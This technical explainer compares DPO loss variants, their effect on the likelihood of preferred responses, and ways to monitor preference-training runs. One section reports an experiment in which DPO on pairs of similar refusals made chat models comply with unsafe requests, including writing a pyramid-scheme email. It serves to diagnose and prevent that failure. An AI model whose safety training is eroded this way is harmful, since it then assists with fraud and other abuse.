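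An SFT term can make the answers worse. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* using odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which compares the odds π/(1 − π) of the two responses and normally includes an SFT term. Starting from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already gone through SFT, ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the term and 24.1% without it, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. They gave the SFT term its full weight, and a small α may do less harm.

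### Losses with a finite target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the margin a finite target by replacing the logistic function with a squared error:

(m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target margin is 5. IPO widens the margin when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above. IPO gives the two responses equal weight, so its step on a single pair below the target has the same direction as DPO's. Any advantage for y⁺ on that pair must come from stopping earlier.

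Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) sets a target for each response as well. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the changes in the two log-probabilities since the reference model, and c for 1/(2β). In the form that Mouiche and Bahi used, the loss is

−log σ(β · m) + (r⁺ − c)² + (r⁻ + c)²

With β = 0.1, the targets are a rise of 5 in the log-probability of y⁺ and a fall of 5 in that of y⁻. If y⁺ has fallen by 1 and y⁻ by 4, the weight of the pull on y⁺ is 12.04 and the weight of the push on y⁻ is 2.04, so the loss acts much more strongly to raise y⁺ than to lower y⁻. The DPO term contributes only 0.04 to each weight and the squared terms contribute the rest, so in this form Cal-DPO is mostly a regression towards the two targets.

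The targets are the same for every pair, however much the two responses truly differ in quality. They also require y⁺, the preferred response, to become more likely, which is wrong when it is worse than the model's usual answers.

### Losses that weaken the push

DPO-Shift multiplies the change in y⁻ by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β · r⁺ − f · β · r⁻)

The ratio of pull to push becomes 1/f, where f can stay fixed or change linearly during training. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of DPO, the change in the likelihood of y⁺ differs by (1 − f) times a quantity with the sign of ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. If the two gradients mostly agree, a smaller f therefore makes y⁺ more likely. The step also changes ranking accuracy by (1 − f) times a quantity with the sign of ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖². That quantity was negative for 81.7% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so making y⁺ more likely in this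 way usually lowers ranking accuracy somewhat.

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1 to limit this drawback. But an f of 0.95 raises the ratio only to 1.05, and the second case in the table above requires a ratio of 1.6.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes another way to limit the push to lower the probability of y⁻. Its method, bounded DPO, replaces that probability in the loss with a mixture that weights the current model by λ and the reference model by 1 − λ. Even if y⁻ becomes impossible under the current model, it then contributes at most −log(1 − λ) to the margin, or 0.69 with λ = 0.5. Any further increase in the margin has to come from raising the probability of y⁺.

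Both methods treat a likely and an unlikely y⁻ alike, although the squeezing effect is worst when y⁻ is unlikely. Gate-DPO, the method of Mouiche and Bahi, sets a separate factor for each pair from the current probability of y⁻:

−log σ(β · [r⁺ − g · r⁻]), with g = σ(a · (s − τ))

Here s is either the geometric mean of the token probabilities in y⁻ or their 10th percentile, τ is a threshold, and a sets how sharp the transition is. Training treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. With the default values for the geometric mean, τ = 0.10 and a = 50, the push is intact at s = 0.3. The factor is 0.5 at s = 0.10 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. The default threshold for the 10th percentile is 0.005, so the factor never drops below 0.44.

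The gate also slows the decline of the weight that both responses share. Suppose β = 0.1, the log-probability of y⁺ is unchanged and that of y⁻ has fallen by 20. Under DPO the shared weight is 0.012. With g = 0.5, the fall in y⁻ counts only half, so the weight is 0.027 and the pull on y⁺ is more than twice as strong as under DPO. The push on y⁻ is half the shared weight, or 0.013, which is no weaker than under DPO. The push becomes weaker only when g is much smaller. On Pythia-410M, the average weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples under DPO and by about 25% with gating.

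Reward calibration, from Chen and colleagues, works with any of these losses. It leaves the value of the loss alone and rescales the two gradients so that the ratio of pull to push equals R, the centre of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. In the second case in the table, R is 2. The method multiplies the pull by 1.41 and the push by 0.71, and the first-order changes become

| | Change in y⁺ | Change in y⁻ | Change in margin |
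|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6C | −2.4C | +1.8C |
| DPO with reward calibration | +0.28C | −0.57C | +0.85C |

The preferred response now gains probability, but the margin grows less than half as fast. Computing exact gradient norms for each response would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates them from the output layer or the last adapter (a small set of added weights) and averages the estimates over recent steps. Training Mistral-7B with this method took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

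On Pythia-2.8B, reward calibration raised DPO's average on four benchmarks from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the smoothing. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average on six benchmarks by 0.5 points. The 12-point gain on Mistral-7B is hard to interpret because the DPO run without calibration scored exactly the same on three benchmarks as a collapsed run with another loss, yet scored normally on school mathematics. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate for all losses on a given model, so the baselines were not tuned individually.

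### Losses without a reference model

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) compares the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model. With T⁺ and T⁻ for the lengths of the two responses, the loss is

−log σ( (β/T⁺) · log π_θ(y⁺|x) − (β/T⁻) · log π_θ(y⁻|x) − γ )

γ is the target lead of y⁺ over the rejected response. Some papers, including Sun's, multiply γ by β, so the same value of γ can mean different targets in different papers. SimPO saves computation by omitting the reference model, but its loss doesn't explicitly keep the trained model close to a reference or prevent both responses from becoming less likely.

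The ratio of pull to push is T⁻/T⁺, so if y⁻ is twice as long as y⁺, the pull gets twice the weight of the push. A longer response often has a larger gradient, and if the gradient norm grew exactly in proportion to length, this ratio would be at the centre of the disentanglement band. Responses of equal length get equal weights, as in DPO.

One argument for dropping the reference model is that DPO can reduce the weight on a pair too early when the reference model gives y⁻ a higher probability than y⁺. The weight depends on how far training has shifted the log-probability gap between the two responses, not on which response is now more likely. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* and give an example with β = 1. The reference model gives y⁻ a log-probability 3 higher than that of y⁺, and training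 has cut the difference to 1. The margin is therefore 2, and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although y⁻ is still more likely than y⁺.

With β = 0.1, a lead of 3 makes little difference, but total log-probabilities often differ by much more. If y⁻ starts 30 ahead, the weight has fallen to 9% of its starting value by the time the two responses are equally likely. y⁻ often starts ahead. Even under a reference model that had been trained with SimPO, it was the more likely response in about 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs.

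Their method, Hybrid-DPO, uses the reference model's comparison only when it favours y⁺ and otherwise treats the two responses as equally likely under that model. On the pair with a lead of 30, the weight begins at 0.095 instead of 0.05 and stays above 0.05 until the two responses are equally likely under the model being trained. Yuan, Yu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on conversational benchmarks.

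There are two reasons for caution about the diagnosis. The reference model may give y⁻ a higher likelihood merely because y⁻ is shorter. The loss of signal also follows from the penalty on moving away from the reference model, and Hybrid-DPO relaxes that penalty on some pairs. The method trains harder on these pairs but still keeps the upward pull on y⁺ equal to the downward push on y⁻, so it doesn't protect y⁺ from losing likelihood.

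The table gives the value of each loss for the imagined models A, B and C from earlier, which all have a margin of 20. The brackets show the changes in y⁺ and y⁻. All rows use β = 0.1 except SimPO, where β = 2, γ = 0.5 and both responses have 100 tokens. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | Ratio of pull to push | A (+10, −10) | B (0, −20) | C (−20, −40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
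| DPO | 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 6 while y⁺ is below its starting level, otherwise 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 8.00 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 0.01 | Rises as the margin grows | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| IPO | 1 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Cal-DPO | Depends on the distance to each target | 50 | 250 | 1,850 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.160 | 0.201 | 0.313 |
| SimPO | T⁻/T⁺ | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

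### A comparison on one small model

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M with several of these losses, using about 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs and β = 0.1 throughout. The figures are average changes in log-probability since SFT.

| Loss | Change in y⁺ | Change in y⁻ | Margin | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
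| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

The losses that kept y⁺ near or above its starting level also produced much smaller margins and moved unrelated responses far less, so part of their advantage may be that they changed the model less. The IPO result makes this likely, because IPO weights the two responses equally, as DPO does, yet y⁺ fell by 1 under IPO and by 12 under DPO. It would be fairer to stop DPO when its margin reached about 8.5, or to use a larger β, and then compare y⁺. IPO's average margin was well above its target of 5, so the target did not determine the margin on the measured responses.

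The figures for unrelated responses also need care, because that group includes not only answers to other questions but also shuffled words and random text, which a model doesn't need to keep likely. In a separate test of gate thresholds on the same model, with the same number of pairs and epochs, DPO lowered y⁺ by 4.84 and the geometric-mean gate raised it by 3.50. The two methods ranked in the same order as before, but the sizes of the changes were quite different.

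The change in y⁺ under DPO also depended heavily on the model. On Anthropic-HH, y⁺ fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Gating raised y⁺ in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

There is little evidence yet that gating improves the answers. Two GPT judges compared gated and ungated versions of four losses on 30 prompts, and the gated versions won between 52% and 69% of the time. With so few prompts, the lower win rates are indistinguishable from a tie. The judges also chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer rather than judging overall quality, and Mouiche and Bahi note that models trained with and without gating often repeated themselves.

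### β, learning rate, epochs and length

β sets the margin at which training loses interest in a pair, so to speak. The table shows how far the margin must grow before the DPO weight has halved, along with IPO's target.

| β | Margin at which the DPO weight has halved | IPO's target margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 50 |

A smaller β therefore lets both log-probabilities move much further before the loss levels off. If the gradients lower the log-probability of y⁺ along with that of y⁻, it can also fall further. A smaller β also shrinks the raw gradient by a constant factor, but AdamW largely cancels this. Lowering β while keeping the learning rate the same should lead to larger changes by the end of a long run.

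The learning rate and the number of epochs determine how far training moves the model. Doubling either has a broadly similar effect on likelihoods as long as the steps stay small, but a high learning rate risks unstable updates, and extra epochs risk overfitting to the stored responses. Ren and Sutherland saw the likelihood of y⁺ rise early in DPO and fall later, so stopping sooner can avoid the fall. The large falls on Pythia-410M came after five passes over a small dataset in batches of 4, or about 6,250 updates. Chen and colleagues' runs made one pass over the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 32, or about 1,900 updates.

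Published learning rates for DPO are low. Mouiche and Bahi used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whereas they used 6 × 10⁻⁶ for the SFT stage in one of their experiments. Training only adapters may call for a higher rate, and Chen and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁴ for Pythia-2.8B.

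Length normalisation changes what β means. In length-normalised DPO, the loss divides the change in each log-probability by the number of tokens:

−log σ(β · [r⁺/T⁺ − r⁻/T⁻])

A response of T tokens then has an effective β of β/T. A β of 25 would be very large in plain DPO, but for a 250-token response it gives an effective value of 0.1, the usual setting. For a 1,000-token response the effective value is 0.025, so long responses can move further in total before the weight falls.

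Like SimPO, length-normalised DPO has a pull-to-push ratio of T⁻/T⁺. This protects the likelihood of y⁺ when y⁻ is longer, which is where Razin and colleagues' similarity score tends to predict the largest falls. When y⁺ is longer, the ratio is below 1 and the push gets more weight, but the longer y⁺ usually has a larger gradient, which offsets this. Normalisation also reduces the incentive to widen the margin through length alone.

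None of these settings carries over safely from one loss to another. *Apertus 1.5* ran separate searches over learning rate, β and batch size for plain, length-normalised and online DPO.

### Whether the variants beat a tuned DPO

Researchers who introduce a loss usually compare it with DPO, but often put more effort into tuning the new method. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses with the same search, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On the fairly easy task of summarising Reddit posts, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons against reference summaries, and those trained with DPO won 91.2%. For general instructions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and scored it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts where another model judges the responses.

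| Loss | Depends only on the difference between the responses | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 2.6 |
| SimPO | Yes | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Yes | 20.9 |
| IPO | Yes | 19.1 |
| DPO | Yes | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | No | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | No | 15.2 |
| NCA | No | 15.1 |
| ASFT | No | 13.5 |

The margins of error are about 1.5 to 2 points either way, so SimPO's lead over DPO is not clear. The gap between the first four losses and the other four is more consistent. The first four only compare y⁺ with y⁻, while the others push each response towards its own goal, either as well or instead. Every loss in the first group beat every loss in the second on this benchmark. The same was true with Mistral 7B, but results with Llama 3.2 3B were mixed.

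Cal-DPO kept the likelihood of y⁺ up on Pythia-410M, yet here it did worse than DPO, which doesn't constrain the likelihood of either response. Keeping y⁺ likely evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses in the second group use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all responses to a prompt, which doesn't help rank them. On their account, this matters only for moderately difficult tasks, because an easy task leaves capacity to spare and neither kind of loss achieves much on a very hard one. This remains a hypothesis, although smaller controlled experiments support it.

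Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. ORPO and a related loss, ASFT, originally had no β parameter. Adding one and tuning it raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 points with ASFT. It also raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, using GSM8K and five runs per loss. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. This is limited evidence that the losses perform equally well, because five noisy runs and such a strict test could miss sizeable differences. ORPO, for example, scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but the difference was not significant. A bug had also removed the variation between random seeds, although reruns of five algorithms after the fix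 gave the same ranking.

SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Its settings may explain this. Li used β = 0.1 for every loss and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With those values, y⁺ reaches its target lead only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than that of y⁻, so a typical token in y⁺ would be about 150 times as likely as one in y⁻. At 7 billion parameters, with the same settings but using adapters, SimPO did best, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Rankings at one model size are therefore a poor guide to rankings at another. On a harder mathematics benchmark, SimPO, SFT, DPO and two other methods were within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters.

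Two smaller comparisons also found no reliable gain over DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, CPO, ORPO and KTO (a loss for unpaired ratings) did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that CPO and KTO did not beat DPO on conversational benchmarks with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

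Some variants seem to improve on tuned DPO. Wang and colleagues selected DPO's settings and checkpoints on held-out prompts, without using the AlpacaEval test scores, and compared it with a controlled version of DPO. On Qwen3-1.7B, the controlled version won between 83.6% and 87.9% of comparisons, depending on the schedule, compared with 72.1% for DPO. On Llama-3-8B, it won between 69.5% and 77.5%, compared with 67.1% for DPO.

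With Sun's penalty on the greedy answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.8% with DPO and 44.0% with SimPO. Gemma-2-9B reached 78.2% with the penalty, 66.9% with DPO and 73.1% with SimPO. Sun reports results for the penalty settings that scored best on AlpacaEval 2, so some of the lead may come from choosing settings on the same benchmark used for the comparison.

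DPO or its length-normalised form is a sensible loss to tune first, with one epoch, a learning rate between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for full training, and several values of β around an effective 0.1. If the likelihood of y⁺ falls and the answers get worse, an earlier checkpoint or a larger β is easier to try than a new loss.

After that, the choice of loss depends on why the likelihood of y⁺ falls. DPO-Positive suits tasks with few correct answers, such as mathematics. Gating suits pairs from other models in which y⁻ is already unlikely. Length normalisation is the natural first change when the two responses in a pair differ greatly in length. These recommendations are based mainly on how the losses work, since no controlled comparison has yet tested them by type of data. The chosen loss needs its own search over β and the learning rate, and its comparison with DPO should use prompts held out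 from that search.

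## Checking a training run for harmful shifts in probability

The loss in a DPO run can fall as expected while the preferred responses become steadily less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on the same 100 Anthropic-HH pairs for 1,000 epochs. The table shows average log-probabilities.

| Epoch | y⁺ | y⁻ | Difference |
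|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first and last rows, the log-probability of y⁺ fell by 61.1 and that of y⁻ fell by 178.0. The margin therefore grew by 116.9, and a chart of the loss or the margin would show only improvement. Few developers train for nearly this long, but short runs also need a separate curve for each response.

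Separate curves for y⁺ and y⁻ can show that y⁺ has lost probability, but not which responses outside the preference pairs have gained it. The harm depends on those responses, so a developer also needs to measure the model's probability for text outside the pairs and read samples of its current output.

### What to record

Standard tools already log part of this. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a page in the manual for its training library, lists the log-probabilities and implicit rewards of both responses, the margin, the share of pairs with a positive margin and the entropy of the model's predictions. Rewards from runs with different β are comparable only after dividing each by its own β. Scoring one response by hand shows whether a chart plots totals or per-token averages.

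These training figures are noisy because they come from whichever pairs are in the current batch. A fixed probe set is better. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) sampled 500 training examples, added variants of the responses and tracked the average log-probability of each type. If the change varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20, an average over 500 pairs has a standard error of about 0.9. Some of the probe pairs should come from outside the training set, because the probabilities of training responses and unseen responses can move in different directions.

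For each stored response, the useful quantity is its log-probability at a checkpoint minus its log-probability under the reference model.

| Response to score | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|
| y⁺ and y⁻ | Whether the margin grew through a rise or a fall |
| Paraphrases of y⁺ | Whether equally good wording kept its probability |
| The reference model's greedy response | Whether probability is moving to what was already most likely |
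| An answer that fails in the way training should prevent | Whether the shift is harmful |
| Answers to other prompts | Whether unrelated text is falling too |

The remaining measures are the quality, length, repetitiveness and variety of new answers that the model generates for held-out prompts. The same answers can be used to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, which indicates how far the model has moved.

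The size of a fall in a response's total log-probability means little without the response's length. A fall of 20 over 400 tokens is 0.05 per token, which makes each token about 5% less likely on average. The same fall over 20 tokens is 1 per token, which makes each token about 2.7 times less likely on average.

Whether a response has become less likely also depends on the checkpoint used as the starting point. *ACPO* (2026), which proposes a loss for models that take images and text, describes a DPO run in which the implicit reward of y⁺ rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of y⁻ fell to −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. But a positive implicit reward means that y⁺ was still more likely than under the reference model, so the run does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition. The decline is a reason to compare the checkpoint at the peak with the later one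 on fresh prompts, but it is not in itself evidence of harm.

### Patterns and their likely causes

No single curve identifies a cause, but some combinations narrow it down.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| y⁺ rises and y⁻ falls | The intended change | Variety of answers, and skills outside the preference data |
| Both fall, paraphrases of y⁺ hold up | Probability moving to equally good wording | Quality of fresh answers |
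| Both fall, the greedy response rises | Squeezing, often from an unlikely y⁻ | Repetition, and the starting log-probability of y⁻ |
| Both fall, answers with the opposite meaning rise | Pairs whose responses are too alike | The pairs with the highest CHES scores |
| All stored responses fall, including the greedy one | Probability moving to text outside the probe set | Random samples from the current model |
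| y⁺ stays level, y⁻ falls very far | An SFT term or another support for y⁺ | Skills outside the preference data |
| Both rise | A pull that is too strong for similar responses | Whether fresh answers share the faults of y⁻ |
| The margin grows, fresh answers get worse | Training for too long or too hard | Earlier checkpoints |

If the paraphrases become less probable, the shift may or may not be harmful, and finding out requires looking at newly generated answers. Ren and Sutherland saw every type of stored response eventually become less probable, and a few paraphrases cannot represent all the good answers to a prompt.

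Mouiche and Bahi describe another pattern in which the probability of already unlikely text falls disproportionately far. Splitting the probe pairs by the starting log-probability of y⁻ would reveal this pattern, which an average over all pairs could hide.

A model can change substantially even when the likelihood of y⁺ stays level. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), length-normalised DPO with an SFT term kept the implicit reward of y⁺ between −0.07 and +0.05 while that of y⁻ fell to −14.2, and the model got worse at some kinds of task. The paper suggests that other tasks, such as extracting information from text, may benefit from the concentration of probability because their answers reuse names from the training data.

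### Models that trained to refuse and refused less

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues on unsafe requests. They used two chat models that already refused most such requests, and 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They then trained the models on 85% of the prompts, about 370, for one epoch with β = 0.1.

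They made no attempt to keep the models helpful, so nothing should have competed with refusing. Both models nevertheless refused far less often afterwards.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change in log-probability of y⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

The refusal rates are for the training prompts, and refusals on the test prompts dropped by similar amounts. IPO caused the same problem.

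Much of this is due to the preference pairs. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. One prompt asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, and both of Llama's responses declined in one sentence and offered other help in the next. After training, the model wrote the email. This resembles the "No over Never" experiments, but with whole responses. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and probability moved to answers that complied.

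To test whether pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals were responsible, the researchers trained on each kind separately. Refusal rates dropped in both cases.

The researchers chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell over the epoch. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, at least five times the usual range for full training, so a lower rate might have done less damage. The damage took only about 12 updates, so a check at the end of a long run could come much too late.

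### Three remedies compared

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop. First, they added an SFT term to the loss, choosing the weight that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Second, they replaced the pairs with more distinct ones from SORRY-Bench, in which a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. The responses in these pairs came from many models and were labelled by people. Third, they kept the original pairs but trained only on the 5% with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

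| Training | y⁺, Gemma | y⁺, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| On more distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| On the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

In the last row, the preferred refusals lost a great deal of probability, for Gemma almost as much as in the harmful run, yet the models refused more. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have lower scores, so the filter mostly favours pairs in which training pushes down a harmful answer. The probability that the preferred refusals lost probably therefore went to other refusals. A chart of y⁺'s probability could not have distinguished this run from the harmful one, but a count of refusals would have.

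The filter may have worked partly because it left so little data. It kept 5% of 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch of 32. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. Training on random samples of the same size would separate the effect of the score from the effect of having less data.

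Discarding 95% of the data is also practical only for a narrow aim like refusal. For a broader dataset, building more distinct pairs is the better first remedy. It was one of the two remedies that also made y⁺ more likely.

### When a higher likelihood goes with worse answers

Keeping y⁺ as likely as possible can also make a model worse, despite what the refusal experiment might suggest. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a private set of over 100,000 pairs. They trained for one epoch with six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the two responses once it reaches a target.

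Every 50 training steps, one study measured the average log-probability per token of the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ on held-out pairs. It also used a reward model to score the trained model's answers to 433 varied prompts against those of other models. If the trained model's answer gets reward r and the other model's answer gets r′, the trained model's win probability is σ(r − r′), where σ is the logistic function.

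The best answers came from models that gave y⁺ a moderate likelihood. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. The best checkpoints also did not combine a very likely y⁺ with a very unlikely y⁻. With DPO and IPO, an excessive gap between the two likelihoods was associated with worse answers, especially after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the UltraFeedback epoch. Answer length did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of y⁺, so length does not readily explain the pattern.

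Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to diversity. Models that gave y⁺ a lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, and early in training they also tended to give better answers. On two sets of trivia-style questions testing factual recall, however, models that gave y⁺ a higher likelihood scored better, both on word overlap with the correct answer and when judged by GPT-4o. The likelihood of y⁺ may therefore have less room to fall in a run meant to preserve knowledge than in one meant to improve conversation.

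These results are only associations, because changing β or the loss alters much besides the likelihood of y⁺. All the win probabilities also came from one closed reward model. The learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, were high for DPO, so the point at which answers began to get worse will not be the same in runs with lower rates. The general problem also occurs in other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation, in which further training on the objective makes real performance worse, with DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

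### Two warning signs in the next-token predictions

Shi and colleagues found two signs that the likelihood of y⁺ had fallen too far, both measured over the ten most likely next tokens. One is a drop in the tokens' combined probability. The other is a drop in their entropy, which measures how evenly they share that probability.

A simplified example with the top three tokens shows how the signs differ. The entropies are in bits and are calculated after rescaling the three probabilities to add up to one.

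| Stage | Token from y⁺ | Main alternative | Third token | Entropy | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Moderate fall | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.41 | 0.97 |
| Too far, concentrated | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Too far, spread out | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.55 | 0.60 |

At first, the token from y⁺ becomes less dominant, the alternatives become more likely, and entropy rises. If training continues, an alternative can become dominant, and entropy falls again while the likelihood of y⁺ keeps falling. With DPO and IPO, win probability often began to decline when entropy started to fall. This pattern is also consistent with the squeezing effect.

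With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising but the combined probability of the top ten tokens shrank. When this happens, the model picks tokens outside the top ten more often and its output becomes more random. For example, it may switch languages in the middle of an answer.

The entropy in Hugging Face's standard log covers the whole vocabulary, so a developer has to compute these two measures separately. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training early once the entropy drops below a threshold. The threshold has to suit the task, since a model should spread probability evenly across answers when asked for a random number but not when asked to add two numbers. A fall in entropy is therefore most useful as a reason to evaluate the checkpoint, particularly against the one where entropy peaked.

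### Why ranking accuracy is a weak test

Training logs usually include an accuracy, the share of pairs in which the margin is positive, and it tends to rise during training. A pair counts as correct if training has raised the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the corresponding measure over the whole population of pairs "contextual preference accuracy".

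The DPO loss does control this accuracy. Wills and colleagues prove that

best possible accuracy − model's accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

where the excess loss is the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest that any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best, and 0.005 guarantees one within 10. The best possible accuracy is below 100% when people disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model can expect to exceed 70% on new labels. A much higher figure on the training pairs would then mean that the model had memorised individual labels.

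Both responses can lose probability even when accuracy is perfect, and Wills and colleagues point out that perfect accuracy does not show that the model generates better answers. In the earlier "No over Never" example, the model ended up ranking the pair correctly but answering "Yes" 85% of the time. This is possible because accuracy compares only the two stored responses, and the model can generate responses outside that pair.

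A stricter measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which y⁺ is more likely than y⁻ after training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that well-known open models scored below 60% on most common preference datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, ranked 42% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, or 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect training would have achieved about 99% and 98% respectively (medians over a range of β).

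Much of the shortfall comes from the reference model. If y⁻ starts with a log-probability c higher than that of y⁺, the ranking flips only when the margin reaches c, by which point the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(β · c). With β = 0.1, that loss is 0.47 when c is 5 and 0.049 when c is 30. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic-HH to see how often flips happen. In the Pythia-2.8B run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest, and had mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

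So neither a low ranking accuracy nor a rising one reliably shows whether training is working. The same researchers compared the ranking accuracy of Pythia-2.8B with its win rate on 500 prompts and found that the two rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still improving at that point, so early stopping based on the loss would have missed the decline.

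A model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate even when the preference pairs are neither old nor unrepresentative. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a small example in which the pairs always come from the right distribution. One model has a DPO loss of 0.51 and wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while another has a worse loss of 0.78 but wins 67%.

### When to ignore a fall and when to act

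A fall in the probability of y⁺ can be ignored if newly generated answers are better on the intended task and no worse on the skills the model needs to keep. This is most likely on open-ended requests and when one response in each pair clearly shows the desired behaviour and the other doesn't. In that case, adding an SFT term just to prevent the fall would risk losing the improvement.

It is right to stop training when the answers were improving and have begun to get worse. The best earlier checkpoint is then usable as it is, and a lower learning rate or a larger β may make the next run less fragile. A reversal in the top-ten entropy, a falling top-ten probability or growing repetition is a reason to evaluate newly generated answers immediately, but not to stop if those answers are still improving.

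The data need rebuilding when the unwanted behaviour appears from the first checkpoints and gentler settings only delay it. The first check is how many pairs contain two responses of the same kind, such as two refusals or two wrong solutions. If many do, the options are to remove those with the highest length-normalised CHES scores or write new pairs with a clearer contrast.

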